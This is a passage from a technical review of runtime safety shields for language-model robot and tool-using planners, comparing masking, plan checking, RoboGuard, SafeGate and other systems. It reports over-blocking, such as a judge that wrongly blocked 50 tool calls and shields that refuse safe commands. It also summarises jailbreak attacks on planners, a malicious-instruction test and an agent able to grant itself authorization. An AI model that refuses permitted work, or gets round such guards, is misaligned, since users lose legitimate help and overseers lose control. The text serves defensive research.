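| Safety Chip with GPT-4 | 84.4% | 91.8% | 73.2% | 86.2% | 28.1 s |
| Llama 2, masking only | 77.8% | 84.6% | 81.4% | 87.0% | 10.1 s |
| Llama 2, fine-tuning only | 80.8% | 95.4% | 69.6% | 88.4% | 2.9 s |
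| SELP (both) | 95.2% | 100.0% | 93.6% | 99.4% | 6.4 s |

Masking raised task completion here because the formula contains the task, whereas a shield normally can only remove ways of completing a task. A command to visit seven rooms becomes a formula with "eventually" in front of each room, so the mask also keeps the plan from ending before the drone has visited them all. The automaton is therefore doing part of the planning, and the gain is not evidence that safety rules can be added without reducing task completion.

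Drone plans took 7.6% longer to carry out with masking than with fine-tuning alone, so masking seems to slow execution somewhat. But that average covers only the plans that satisfied the command. Masking added plans to this group, probably for harder commands, so part of the difference may come from the commands rather than the mask.

The table is a rough test of the claim that a model needs an explanation. A small model with only a mask came within seven points of GPT-4 with explanations on the drone tasks and beat it by eight points on the blocks. The two systems also used different translators and planning limits (30 prompts for GPT-4 and 300 seconds for the others), so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the explanation. It does show that masking alone can be enough for a model to find a valid plan when the automaton contains the goal. GPT-4 and Llama 2 are now old, and a current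 model would probably violate fewer constraints unaided.

The Safety Chip works with any model that accepts a prompt, while masking needs access to the model's probabilities.

### Masking a robot's movements

Rules about rooms and objects suit a skill library, but rules about distances need numerical measurements. *SafeDec* (Kapoor, Ganlath and colleagues, 2025) uses signal temporal logic (STL), which has the same operators as LTL but builds its formulas from inequalities over measured quantities, such as "the robot's x-coordinate is above 2". STL also gives each run a score called robustness, which is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if it doesn't. For "always stay out of the region", you can think of the score as the robot's smallest distance from the region so far, counting distances inside the region as negative.

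The experiments used three navigation policies, SPOC, PoliFormer and Flare, which follow instructions such as "find a mug". All three are transformers, the type of network that language models use, and each output token is one complete move, such as a step forward or a turn. Before the policy chooses a move, a simple model of the robot's motion predicts where each one would take it. In *hard constrained decoding*, the program sets a move's logit to −∞ if the predicted run violates the formula, and gives the policy no information about the violation.

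Checking only the next position works because this robot can always turn on the spot, so from any position outside the region it can avoid going in. For a vehicle with momentum, the shield would need the whole winning region, as it did for the car heading for a cliff.

Kapoor and colleagues compared the mask, which is a pre-shield, with a filter, a post-shield that replaces a blocked move with a default one such as turning in place. Both block the moves that the motion model predicts will break the rule. The next table averages the results for the three policies. Each figure being averaged comes from 200 episodes in simulated homes, with forbidden or allowed regions placed at random. The first number in each cell is the share of episodes that kept the rule, and the second is the share that completed the task.

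| Rule | No constraint | Filter | Hard mask | Re-weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out of certain regions | 74.8% / 82.3% | 100% / 75.3% | 100% / 77.3% | 87.8% / 80.7% |
| Visit region 1 before region 2 | 73.0% / 80.7% | 100% / 68.8% | 100% / 72.0% | 91.7% / 77.5% |
| Never return to a region after leaving | 82.7% / 79.8% | 100% / 69.7% | 100% / 72.3% | 95.3% / 77.2% |
| Stay inside allowed regions | 73.0% / 81.3% | 100% / 68.7% | 100% / 72.2% | 87.0% / 76.3% |

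The hard mask completed more tasks than the filter for all three policies under all four rules. The gap averages less than 3 points, which would be within the noise for any single comparison, but the mask did better in all twelve. Since both methods use the same test to block moves, the gap must come mostly from what the robot does when a move is blocked. With the mask, that depends on how the policy ranks the remaining moves.

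Policies with the hard mask completed about 8 percentage points fewer tasks than the unconstrained policies. Much of this gap may come from the rule itself, because a random region can cover the target or the only route to it. Kapoor and colleagues do not report how many episodes were still solvable. The unconstrained successes also include runs that broke the rule. Under the first rule, the published rates imply that between 57.2% and 74.8% of unconstrained episodes were both successful and safe, compared with 77.3% of masked episodes, so the mask increased safe successes. For the other three rules, the published rates do not show whether it did. *STeP* (Torshizi, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports safe success directly. Its system writes STL rules for a robot arm, enforces them and replans after violations, and it achieved 80% safe success on 49 combinations of task and constraint.

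The last column of the table shows *robustness constrained decoding*, which removes nothing. It computes the robustness r_i that would follow each move and adds a bonus to the move's logit:

new z_i = z_i + β · exp(α · r_i)

The constants α and β set how strongly the shield favors safer moves. Every move keeps some probability, so the safety rule is no longer guaranteed to hold in every run. Kapoor and colleagues accept this because their motion model is only approximate, so a move that looks slightly unsafe may be safe.

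The re-weighting formula can reduce the probability of a harmless step more than that of a violation. Suppose α = 1, β = 10, and the policy steps forward with probability 0.75 and turns with probability 0.25. If the robot is 0.1 metres outside a forbidden region and a step would take it 0.1 metres inside, the bonus lowers the probability of the step to 0.29. If the robot is 0.5 metres away, its closest approach so far, and a step would take it to 0.3 metres, the probability falls to 0.13. The harmless step's probability falls further because the exponential is steeper where the robustness is high. A hard mask would give 0 in the first case and 0.75 in the second. Re-weighting can therefore keep a robot well away from places it is allowed to enter, and unlike the hard mask it is not maximally permissive even on its own model.

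On a second benchmark, with fragile and dangerous objects, re-weighting did not always give the better compromise. Adding the hard mask to Flare reduced the safety cost from 0.192 to 0.115 and raised task success from 82% to 84%, while re-weighting reduced the cost only to 0.155 and lowered success to 79%. For SafeVLA, a policy that had already learned from safety penalties, the hard mask reduced the cost from 0.205 to 0.015 but lowered success from 86.5% to 82%, while re-weighting reduced the cost to 0.060 and lowered success only to 86%.

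### Why a mask can lead to a poor plan

Suppose a robot has to fetch a towel and must never enter the bedroom. The language model chooses "walk to hallway" as the first step with probability 0.6 and "walk to laundry" with probability 0.4. From the hallway, it chooses the bedroom, which has towels, with probability 0.95 and the balcony, which has none, with probability 0.05. In the laundry, it always chooses to pick up a towel.

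| Plan | No rule | Model's own preferences among plans that keep the rule | Mask at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway, bedroom | 0.57 | 0 | 0 |
| Hallway, balcony | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.60 |
| Laundry, towel | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.40 |

The mask sends the robot to the balcony in 60% of runs, although the model gave that plan a probability of 0.03. The shield isn't at fault, since entering the hallway breaks no rule and blocking it would be over-blocking. The robot ends up on the balcony because the model chooses the hallway to reach the bedroom, and the mask removes the bedroom only after that choice.

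Kapoor and colleagues call the middle column the ideal. It takes the model's probability for each plan, sets it to zero if the plan breaks the rule, and divides by the total that remains. Masking step by step matches this ideal only if the rule allows the same share of continuations after each allowed step. Here it allows 5% after the hallway and 100% after the laundry. A reinforcement-learning agent would learn from its rewards that the hallway is useless under this shield, but a planner whose training is over cannot. Kapoor and colleagues also describe another problem with filtering. The policy predicts its next move from the moves it has already generated, so if the filter has replaced one of these, the prediction is based on a move the robot did not make.

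Drawing whole plans until one keeps the rule would give the middle column exactly and would take 1/0.43 ≈ 2.3 draws on average. If only one plan in a hundred keeps the rule, it takes a hundred draws on average, and a robot that is already moving may not have time for that many.

Some newer systems look only a short way ahead. In *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* (2026), the policy proposes several short sequences of movements, and a second model predicts which facts each one would change. The program passes these predictions through the automaton, executes the sequence likely to make the most progress towards an accepting state, and repeats. For rules of the form "never go there", it uses robustness instead, because progress through the automaton gives little guidance on how to stay clear of an area. In the towel example, two-step sequences would be enough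 to show that the hallway usually leads to the bedroom, but a sequence that ended at the hallway would be too short.

*Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* (2026) derives a formula for the smallest change to a model's action distribution that achieves a chosen level of STL satisfaction. If the level is 90% and the change is quantified by relative entropy, a standard measure of how far two distributions differ, the probabilities for the three towel plans become 0.10 for the bedroom, 0.06 for the balcony and 0.84 for the laundry. The designer sets the remaining risk directly, whereas α and β in Kapoor and colleagues' formula have no fixed relation to it.

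The model can also be trained with the rule. *Logic-VLA* (2026) further trains an existing vision-language-action model to fly a simulated drone through warehouses, with STL rules as part of the model's input. This does not require a list of tokens to mask, and the policy receives the rule before its first move. But nothing removes a forbidden movement if the trained policy still produces one.

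## What happens when a shield checks a language-model plan and rejects or repairs it?

Masking limits a planner's options before it chooses. A system can also let the language model write a step or a whole plan and then check it, as a post-shield does. If the output breaks a rule, the system can reject it, repair it, ask the model for another, or consult a person.

In the towel example, the mask removed the bedroom only after the robot had chosen the hallway. Checking the whole plan avoids this trap because the checker rejects "hallway, bedroom" before the robot moves, so the model can start again from the beginning. But the check relies on a prediction of what each step will do, so a plan that passes can still break a rule if the robot meets something the prediction left out.

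### Asking for another plan

Starting again helps only if the model produces a different plan. Many programs always take the model's most likely output, which in the towel example is "hallway, bedroom". The model would repeat this plan on every attempt unless the program added something to its input.

*Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (2026) adds a written report that gives the step at which the plan failed, the rule, the cause, the objects involved, a possible correction, and an instruction to abort if no safe plan exists. The abort option stops the system from retrying an impossible task forever. But the model itself judges whether the task is impossible, and if it aborts too early, the checker has no plan to test, so it cannot detect the mistake.

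The Safety Chip experiments did not establish how much such explanations contribute. *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (2026) tests this for a system that plans for machines with several components. With replanning and detailed feedback, the system completed 76.4% of tasks with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 87.9% with GPT-5 and 81.4% with Qwen3.7-Plus. Removing replanning lowered success for all three models, as did simplifying the feedback while keeping replanning.

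According to *SafeInferCom* (2026), even with good feedback, a planner can repeat the same error until its budget runs out, for example by moving a block before clearing the one on top of it. Plans that pass may also contain unnecessary steps.

Repair takes longer as problems grow. *Logic-Based Verification of Task Allocation for LLM-Enabled Multi-Agent Manufacturing Systems* (2026) reports three factory scenarios of increasing size. The average number of repair attempts rose from 1.8 to 2.2 to 3.9, and the average checking time rose from 0.1 to 1.53 to 25.46 seconds. The final plans still broke some rules because the language model sometimes misinterpreted the violation reports. When the attempts run out, the system can refuse the task, or it can execute a plan known to be faulty and give up the guarantee that the rules are followed.

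### Rules written for the room

Someone has to write a checker's rules, and formulas about particular rooms are useless in another building. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, which writes its own formulas as the robot explores. The designer supplies a list of the robot's commands and some rules in English. The main experiments used three rules: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and avoid hazardous areas.

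The robot's sensors build a map of regions, objects and the paths between them. A language model, GPT-4o in the experiments, receives the map and the rules, reasons through each rule in turn and writes LTL formulas for this particular place. If the map contains a construction area, the model might write

G ¬goto(construction_area_1)

For a rule against blocking a doorway a, its instructions suggest

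G(goto(a) → F ¬goto(a))

so the robot may go to the doorway but may not end its plan there. The program joins all the formulas with "and".

The model that writes the formulas never receives the user's request, so an attacker who talks the planner into a harmful plan cannot directly influence them. This may cause some over-blocking, because the model also doesn't see a user's legitimate reasons for a request. Ravichandran and colleagues mention that the model must recognize a hammer as a possible weapon. If it forbids the robot to approach the hammer, it also blocks a user who wants to hang a picture.

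The instructions also tell the model to write as many constraints as safety requires but not to be "too conservative". The shield's permissiveness therefore depends partly on how well the language model follows that instruction, whereas in the classical shield it follows from the algorithm.

RoboGuard next turns the formulas into an automaton and runs the proposed plan through it. If the automaton ends in an accepting state, the plan goes to the robot unchanged, so RoboGuard blocks no plan that satisfies its formulas. Ravichandran and colleagues say that when a plan fails, RoboGuard synthesizes a new one that follows it as far as safety allows. But their printed algorithm returns only the safety formula, with none of the proposed steps.

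Suppose a plan tells a robot to inspect a desk, enter the construction area and come back. A careful repair would keep the inspection and drop the trip to the construction area. But the safety formula doesn't include the inspection, and a robot that stands still satisfies it, so the repair amounts to cancelling the whole plan.

The formulas also refer to commands instead of positions. The robot's "goto" command finds its own route, so a formula that forbids going to region 1 doesn't by itself stop the robot from crossing region 1 on the way to region 2.

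The main test of RoboGuard used seven harmful behaviours, such as blocking an emergency exit or colliding with a person, each worded ten ways and tried in three kinds of environment. An automated method for bypassing a model's safety training got the unguarded planner to comply in 92.3% of cases. RoboGuard reduced this to 2.3%, or 5.2% when the attacker had access to the guard's internal state. Removing step-by-step reasoning from the rule-writing model roughly tripled attack success in the office environments, from 4.3% to 12.8%.

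On safe tasks, the robot succeeded in 100% of cases with and without RoboGuard. But there were only ten such tasks, including "Inspect the plant" and "Count the number of chairs in the room", and none came close to what the rules forbid. If each ran once in each kind of environment, 30 successes out of 30 would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to 11.6%. A supplementary test used harder cases, such as looking for a fire near a desk under a rule to avoid hazardous areas, and RoboGuard allowed all of those too. That test left out the privacy rule because a rescue robot has to look for people. The amount of over-blocking therefore depends partly on which rules are chosen, before they are turned into formulas.

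### Checking the command before there is a plan

*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) reports that RoboGuard, when tested on other tasks, accepted only 74.7% of the safe ones. The paper's own system, SafeGate, starts with the user's command. A language model checks the action, the surroundings and the available information about the person for hazards, considering four types of harm for each. SafeGate then matches each hazard with a human-written template of conditions that prevent it.

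A fixed procedure then rejects the command if a severe hazard cannot be prevented, as with throwing a knife at someone. It defers if important information is missing or if a hazard matches no template. For example, SafeGate might ask what is in a bottle before bringing it to someone in the bedroom. It authorizes all other commands.

In SafeGate, an authorized command comes with a "task safety contract" made up of *invariants*, which must hold in every state, *guards*, which must hold before particular actions, and *abort conditions*, which must never become true. The Z3 solver checks these on a simulated run of the plan, and a monitor checks them again while the robot moves. If repeated repairs fail, SafeGate rejects the task.

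SafeGate uses very little temporal logic. One could write an invariant as G φ, an abort condition as G ¬α, and a guard as a rule that relates an action to the state just before it. These are all simple safety properties. The contracts have no operator for "eventually" or "until", and they can express "visit the bedroom before the bathroom" only if the state records which rooms the robot has visited. The main benchmark tested only the decision to authorize, reject or defer, and didn't use the contracts.

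People labelled the benchmark's 230 commands safe, unsafe or ambiguous. The GPT-4o and Gemini baselines received the same information in a single prompt and could also defer.

| System | Safe commands accepted | Safe commands deferred | Unsafe commands accepted | Ambiguous commands deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 4.8% | 0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o | 51.8% | 48.2% | 0% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.0% | 79.5% | 0% | 71.7% |
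| SELP | 85.5% | cannot defer | 26.0% | cannot defer |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | cannot defer | 39.0% | cannot defer |

SafeGate accepted 77 of 83 safe commands and none of the 100 unsafe ones. With only 100 unsafe commands tested, the true rate of accepting them could still be as high as 3.6%. SafeGate's lead over SELP on safe commands is within the range of chance, but its lead over the other methods is not.

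SafeGate deferred 9.2% of all commands, GPT-4o 40.6% and Gemini 51.5%. A low deferral rate is not always good, because the correct response to an ambiguous command is to ask. The published percentages fit 46 ambiguous commands out of 229 (one command seems to have dropped out of the count), so a perfect system would have deferred about 20% of the time. SafeGate asked in 13 of the 46 cases and GPT-4o in 42. SafeGate's low rate therefore reflects both better judgement on safe commands and a tendency not to ask when it should. The finding that it accepted no unsafe commands also leaves out the 33 ambiguous commands that it decided without asking.

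The comparison is not quite fair to RoboGuard and SELP, because both check plans and this benchmark consists of commands. SELP also assumes that the user's request is harmless. Obi and colleagues created both the benchmark and SafeGate's first templates. In a second test, SafeGate blocked all 30 simulated household scenarios, but all of them were hazardous, so a system that refused every command would have done equally well.

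### Replacing single movements on a real robot

A checker can also work on single movements, as post-shields for reinforcement learning do. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) splits a robot's policy into two parts. A large model interprets images and instructions and passes a short list of numbers to a very small network, which also receives distance-sensor readings and chooses the movement.

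The small network is simple enough to analyse before deployment. The analysis finds the regions of sensor readings and inputs from the large model in which the network's choices obey the rules, up to a small statistical error. In those regions, the robot executes the network's choices without a further check. Elsewhere, a shield checks each movement and replaces unsafe ones with safe alternatives.

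The rules are thresholds and use no temporal logic. For example, the robot may not drive forward if the beams pointing straight ahead all measure less than 0.2 metres. Obstacles within 0.2 metres on the left rule out turning left and driving forward, and equally close obstacles on the right rule out turning right and driving forward. A robot with obstacles this close on both sides would therefore have no allowed movement, although a sound shield must always allow at least one.

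The real-world test had 18 episodes. In each, a wheeled robot had to follow a natural-language instruction to reach one of three marked areas in a small room.

| | Reached the goal | Collided | Steps changed by the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| With shield | 61.1% | 0% | 7.8% |
| Without shield | 61.1% | 27.8% | none |

These percentages correspond to 11 successes in 18 episodes both with and without the shield, and to no collisions with it and five without it. If the shield had no effect and the episodes were independent, a difference in collisions at least this large would occur by chance about 4.5% of the time. The shield therefore probably prevented collisions, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the collision rate is 0% to 18.5% with the shield and 10% to 53% without it.

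The equal success rates are weak evidence that the shield leaves task completion unchanged. With 18 episodes per condition, the 95% interval for the difference extends about 30 percentage points either way. A shield that lowered the true success rate from 70% to 50% could fairly easily have produced the same result.

If a collision ended an episode, as it did in the simulator, two unshielded episodes and seven shielded ones ended with neither success nor a collision. In that case, the shield prevented five collisions but didn't increase the number of completed tasks. This is still valuable, since a robot that stops short of its goal usually does less damage than one that hits something.

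The simulator results, which average three random seeds, show a clearer cost in one case.

| Simulated task | Success without shield | Success with shield | Violations without shield | Steps changed by the shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional playground | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0.09% |
| Indoor navigation, custom model | 73.1% | 71.3% | 1.3% | 0.12% |
| Indoor navigation, vision-language-action model | 80.1% | 68.2% | 2.7% | 1.13% |
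| Outdoor navigation | 89.6% | 87.2% | 1.6% | 0.74% |

No shielded policy violated the rules. With the vision-language-action model, however, the shield changed the action at about one step in 90 and reduced the success rate by 11.9 points. An indoor episode can last 500 steps, and one bad substitution is enough to put the robot somewhere its policy handles badly.

### Recovering after a refusal

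In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026), the agent plans medical evacuations and issues tool calls rather than moving a robot. A call might choose a landing zone, request a launch clearance or send a casualty's record to a hospital. The shield applies each call to a copy of its world model, checks the result and carries out the call only if it breaks no rule.

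The rules cover places, times and the content of text. For example, a record containing personal details may go only to approved facilities, and only if someone has authorized this within a certain period. The time rules use past-time temporal logic, with operators such as "at some point in the last hour". The shield can determine at every step whether these rules are satisfied, without estimating how long to wait, but it cannot enforce a liveness property such as "the casualty must reach a surgical facility".

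The main experiment compared 400 simulated episodes with and without the shield. The planner was a fixed program that always tried the fastest facility first, regardless of the rules. After a refusal, it acted on the shield's explanation. If the place was wrong, it tried the next facility, and if an authorization was missing, it requested one and tried again.

Without the shield, the planner delivered the record in every episode but broke a rule in 77.0% of them. With the shield, it delivered in 85.0% of episodes and never broke a rule. The shield rejected at least one call in 308 episodes, and 248 of these (80.5%) still ended in a permitted delivery. The median overhead was two extra tool calls and one extra round of planning.

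The 308 episodes with a refusal are 77.0% of the total, and the unshielded planner broke a rule in the same share of episodes. The shielded planner recovered in 248 of the 308. In the other 60, the agent could reach no permitted facility. The loss of 15 points therefore comes entirely from the rules, and over-blocking prevented no deliveries. The recovery rate of four in five is weak evidence of how well planners recover, because this planner recovered whenever it was possible and the share of impossible cases in the simulator determined the rate. With twice as many impossible cases, the same planner would have recovered in about three cases out of five.

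A language model may not recover so reliably. Kekatos and colleagues also tested a small model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, with and without a malicious instruction, in 12 episodes per condition. The unshielded model reached a forbidden state in six of the 12 episodes with the instruction and one of the 12 without it, and the shielded model never did. The shield refused more calls without the instruction, an average of 4.6 per episode, than with it, an average of 2.4. The researchers recorded refusals and violations but not how many evacuations the model completed.

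This kind of shield is both safer and more permissive when it remembers earlier calls. A simpler checker that considered each call separately refused three of nine legitimate sequences and missed six of nine attacks. It blocked some releases of records because it had no access to earlier authorizations. The full shield made no errors on either set when it also refused calls that were only presumed to break a rule.

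Randomized tests of legitimate behaviour revealed an over-blocking bug that the hand-written tests had missed. Two parts of the program looked up authorizations under different names, so the shield refused all 33 legitimate requests to open a data channel. The researchers fixed this and also found errors that let through actions the shield should have blocked. Three tools could store a record without passing the check on places, and the agent could grant itself an authorization.

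### Rules that are meant to help

Some of LogicGuard's rules serve only to stop the planner from wasting time. Gokhale and colleagues report that the completion rate on household tasks rose from 47% to 72% with LogicGuard.

Part of this gain may come from extra attempts. The critic worked only on tasks that the planner had failed, for up to two rounds, so tasks that had already succeeded could not get worse. If a failed task had a 15% chance of success on each retry even without new rules, two retries would raise completion by 53 × (1 − 0.85²) ≈ 15 points. The comparison does not include a planner that gets the same retries without the rules, so the rules' contribution is unclear.

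In Minecraft, the planner had to find a diamond, which requires first making a series of tools. LogicGuard reduced the average number of actions from 45.5 to 35.8 and increased successful runs from four out of five to all five. Another planner, SayCan, never made even the first tool without LogicGuard because it kept exploring. With rules that forbade exploring until it had the right tools, it succeeded in all five runs.

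Exploring is safe, so a maximally permissive safety shield would have allowed it, and SayCan would still have failed. As with the shield of Politowicz and colleagues, the gain depends on correctly judging which actions are useless.

### What each study counts as a loss

The studies report different losses, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

| Study | What counts as a loss | What does not |
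|---|---|---|
| Ravichandran and colleagues | A safe task that the robot fails | Harmless steps in a rejected plan |
| Obi and colleagues, main benchmark | A safe command that is not accepted | Whether the robot completes an accepted command |
| Corsi and colleagues | An episode that misses the goal | A longer route to the goal |
| Kekatos and colleagues, main experiment | A failed delivery, extra calls and extra planning | Time lost by using a slower facility |
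| Gokhale and colleagues | An unfinished task or extra actions | Blocking a safe action, if the task still succeeds |

Suppose a user asks for a towel and the only towels are in the forbidden bedroom. For RoboGuard and SafeGate, refusing is correct. In the evacuation study, the equivalent refusal counts as a failed delivery, and in the robot study it would lower the success rate.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, recommends a measure called the safe success rate:

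safe success rate = tasks completed correctly by a plan that keeps the rule / all tasks

In the evacuation study, the shield raised the rate of safe success from 23% to 85%, because the unshielded planner usually broke the rules. In the indoor task with the vision-language-action model, the shield lowered this rate to 68.2%. The rate without the shield was at least 77.4% (80.1% success minus 2.7% violations), if the violation rate counts episodes. A shield can add little to a policy that is already safe in almost every episode, so even a small disruption can outweigh the benefit.

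The safe success rate still does not separate failures caused by impossible tasks from those caused by over-blocking. In the evacuation study, all the failures were in episodes with no permitted solution, so the rate would be 100% if it covered only solvable episodes. But the indoor robot had reached most of its goals safely without a shield, so at least nine of the percentage points it lost came from interventions in episodes that had a safe solution.

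## Which results from shielded reinforcement learning hold for language-model robot planners?

The safety proof of Alshiekh and colleagues assumes nothing about how the agent picks its actions, so it also holds when the agent is a language model. But it assumes that the shield has a correct model and correct information about the current state. Other results depend on the agent, usually on its ability to learn or to make a new choice at every step.

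| Result for reinforcement learning | What it assumes | With a language-model planner |
|---|---|---|
| Every shielded run satisfies the rule | The model covers reality, and the shield has the right current state | Holds for any planner, but camera errors and failed skills undermine both assumptions |
| The shield blocks only what it must | The written rule is the intended one | Holds for the written rule, which may be a faulty translation |
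| The agent learns faster and converges to the best allowed policy | The agent keeps learning | Does not apply once training has ended |
| The agent can carry on after a substitute action | The agent chooses each action from the state it is in | Fails if the planner follows a fixed list of steps |
| For rules that tolerate some risk, no shield is both safe and maximally permissive | The shield receives only the history and the next choice | Holds unchanged |

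### Safety with any planner

*Physical Agentic AI* (2026) tested a crew of simulated robots controlled by a language model. When the model worked alone, 53% of dispatches were false, meaning that the system should have refused the command but sent it to a robot. The full system reduced this to 23% without enforcement and to zero with it. The enforced checks also stopped all eight faults that the experimenters injected, without blocking anything legitimate. But with only eight faults, the true miss rate could be as high as 37%.

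Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics*, prove a guarantee for a robot that maintains a base on the Moon while a large AI model proposes its steps. The robot relies on the planner's assumptions for reversible actions, but before an irreversible one it verifies every precondition with its sensors or by asking Earth. Pulling a power module out of a live unit, for example, is irreversible because it ruins the connector. The robot records each fact as true, false or undecided, and neither the planner nor the inventory list can change these records.

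If the measurements are correct, the robot never starts an irreversible action whose precondition is false, whatever the planner proposes. In 21,000 simulated trials with correct measurements, the robot took no hazardous action, while a method that always acted on the planner's assumptions took one in 7% of trials. Distinguishing irreversible actions from reversible ones also saves time. The median run took 1.10 times as long as the fastest run on the same mission, compared with 1.50 times for a method that verifies the preconditions of every action.

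The proof assumes that a reversible action with a false precondition aborts and changes nothing. That may not be true in a kitchen, where a robot reaching for a missing cup can knock over a glass. The designer would then have to treat many ordinary movements as irreversible, and the robot would need far more checks.

### Reading the predicates

To enforce a rule such as "stay away from people", a robot's shield has to decide from sensor data whether a person is nearby. Deciding from sensor data whether a proposition is currently true is called predicate grounding. The grid-world shields in the earlier sections mostly read such facts directly from the simulator, as the Safety Chip did in VirtualHome.

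*SkillWrapper* (2025) measured how often a vision-language model judged such propositions correctly on real robots. It was right in 86.7% of cases on a Franka arm, which had 11 propositions, and in 98.5% on a two-armed Kuka robot, which had 13. If errors were independent and equally likely for each proposition, the model would judge all 11 correctly only 21% of the time and all 13 correctly 82% of the time. The paper notes that a single wrong value can make planning fail.

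Models judge some propositions much more accurately than others. In the household tasks of *ViPlan* (2025), no tested model reached 90% accuracy in judging whether one object was next to another, whether something was open, or whether the robot could reach an object. Safety rules often depend on such facts, though newer models may judge them more accurately.

A grounding error can lead a shield to allow a step that breaks the rule, as when it misses a person, or to block a safe step, as when it mistakes a coat for a person. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) reduces the first kind of error but increases the second. For each image, its perception component outputs a set of possible states that contains the true one with a probability the designer chooses. The shield allows an action only if it is acceptable in every state in the set, so it blocks more actions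 when the image is unclear.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose a plan has 20 steps, all of them safe, and at each step the shield wrongly reports a hazard with probability 0.01. If the errors are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18

If the shield checks several propositions at each step, the risk grows quickly.

| False-alarm rate per check | One check per step | Five checks per step |
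|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% |
| 1% | 18% | 63% |
| 5% | 64% | 99% |

The error rates from *SkillWrapper* combine false alarms with missed facts, so they cannot be used directly. But they suggest that a rate of 1% per check would be good by 2025 standards.

The effect of a false alarm depends on what follows it. If any alarm cancels the plan, the system with five checks per step completes 37% of safe plans at a false-alarm rate of 1%. If the planner recovers from each alarm with probability 0.8, a check ends the plan with probability 0.002 instead of 0.01, and the system completes 0.998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 82% of safe plans. In this example, recovery therefore increases the share of safe plans completed more than any plausible improvement in the rule would.

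A designer can also require two readings to detect a hazard before the shield intervenes. With one check per step and independent errors, the chance of a false alarm during the plan falls from 18% to 0.2%. But if each reading misses a real hazard with probability 0.01, the shield misses it with probability 1 − 0.99² ≈ 0.02. Repeated readings also help less when errors persist, since a coat that looks like a person in one image will probably look like one in the next.

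### The written rule and the intended rule

A maximally permissive shield allows everything the written rule allows. Suppose a family doesn't want a robot to disturb anyone in the bedroom. The simplest formula is

G ¬bedroom

which bans the robot from the bedroom altogether. If the only towels are there, the robot can never fetch one. A formula closer to the family's wish is

G((¬bedroom ∧ X bedroom) → ¬occupied)

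That is, the robot can enter the bedroom at the next step only if the bedroom is empty now. If someone is in the room for 8 hours a day, the robot can fetch towels during the other 16. The shield enforcing the first formula blocks the robot for all 24 hours, even though it is maximally permissive for that formula.

A small change in the wording can remove this gain. The formula G ¬(bedroom ∧ occupied) also seems to forbid the bedroom only while someone is there, but a person might walk in while the robot is inside, which would break the rule. A classical shield treats people as opponents, so it would never let the robot enter unless its model included enough warning for the robot to leave in time. Without such warning, the shield would block as much as under the total ban.

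The shield needs only the robot's position to enforce the ban. The conditional rule adds a predicate for whether anyone is in the bedroom, so each error in detecting people now matters. If the detector misses an occupant in 5% of cases, the robot walks in on someone in 5% of its attempts to enter an occupied room.

Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots*, use conditional rules throughout, such as "never touch a person while holding a knife" instead of "never touch a person". Their system, RuleGraph, splits an instruction into parts, discards the harmful ones and plans for the rest. On 97 long instructions that mixed safe and harmful requests, it completed the legitimate part in 81 cases and carried out none of the harmful requests. Language models write and check the rules, so these results are empirical and come with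 no formal guarantee. RuleGraph also drops any rule that would make a legitimate part impossible. This avoids some over-blocking, but can remove a needed rule if a part is wrongly judged legitimate.

### Errors in translation

A classical shield can enforce a rule stated in English only after the rule has been translated into a formula. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) tested three systems that do this automatically. It divided the task into replacing phrases with placeholders, translating the resulting sentence, and matching each placeholder to a proposition in the actual setting. The best system produced a correct final formula in 54.4% of search-and-rescue cases, 60.1% of traffic-light cases and 46.2% of warehouse cases. The other two ranged from 26.2% to 38.4%. All three did well on the first two steps and poorly on the matching, so a formula can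 have the right structure but refer to the wrong object.

Small models produce correct formulas considerably more often when they are given relevant examples and their output is restricted to well-formed formulas. With the best configuration in *LTLGuard* (2026), a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model went from 31.4% correct formulas to 67.1%. Of its formulas, 92.8% were well-formed, so about a quarter of its output was valid logic with the wrong meaning, which a syntax checker cannot catch.

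These accuracy figures don't show whether the wrong formulas were too strict or too loose. A test of permissiveness would have to count formulas that block safe steps separately from those that allow dangerous ones. The unchecked formulas in the Safety Chip experiments did both, since they lowered task success as well as compliance.

### Replanning instead of learning

A reinforcement-learning agent that keeps training converges, under the conditions described earlier, to the best policy its shield allows. This result does not hold for a language-model planner whose training has ended. When the shield refuses an action, the refusal changes the planner's input for the current task, but unless the system stores what happened, the planner starts the next task with the same tendencies.

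The Minecraft experiments of Gokhale and colleagues show signs of this. One planner's actions failed 23% of the time without the learned rules and 4.5% of the time with them, but the shield blocked another 15%. If the 4.5% and 15% are shares of the same total, the planner still chose badly about a fifth of the time, so the improvement came mostly from the rules.

A planner that cannot use refusals may stall. In *MENTOR*, Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) studied language models that act by calling software tools, such as a booking system. In one task, the user asked for a business-class seat that company rules did not allow, and the correct response was to book economy. A shield called AgentSpec blocked the business-class request in 13 of 20 runs without suggesting an alternative, and in 5 runs the agent booked no flight.

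In a harder case, a shield called DynaGuard blocked 50 calls in a row. Its judge, a language model, blocked them for lacking a user confirmation that the rules did not require for this task. The judge's input also left out the calls it had already blocked, so it kept giving the same explanation. The agent kept cycling through the same three calls until it reached the limit. More attempts would not have helped, because the shield was wrong and the agent had no way to challenge it.

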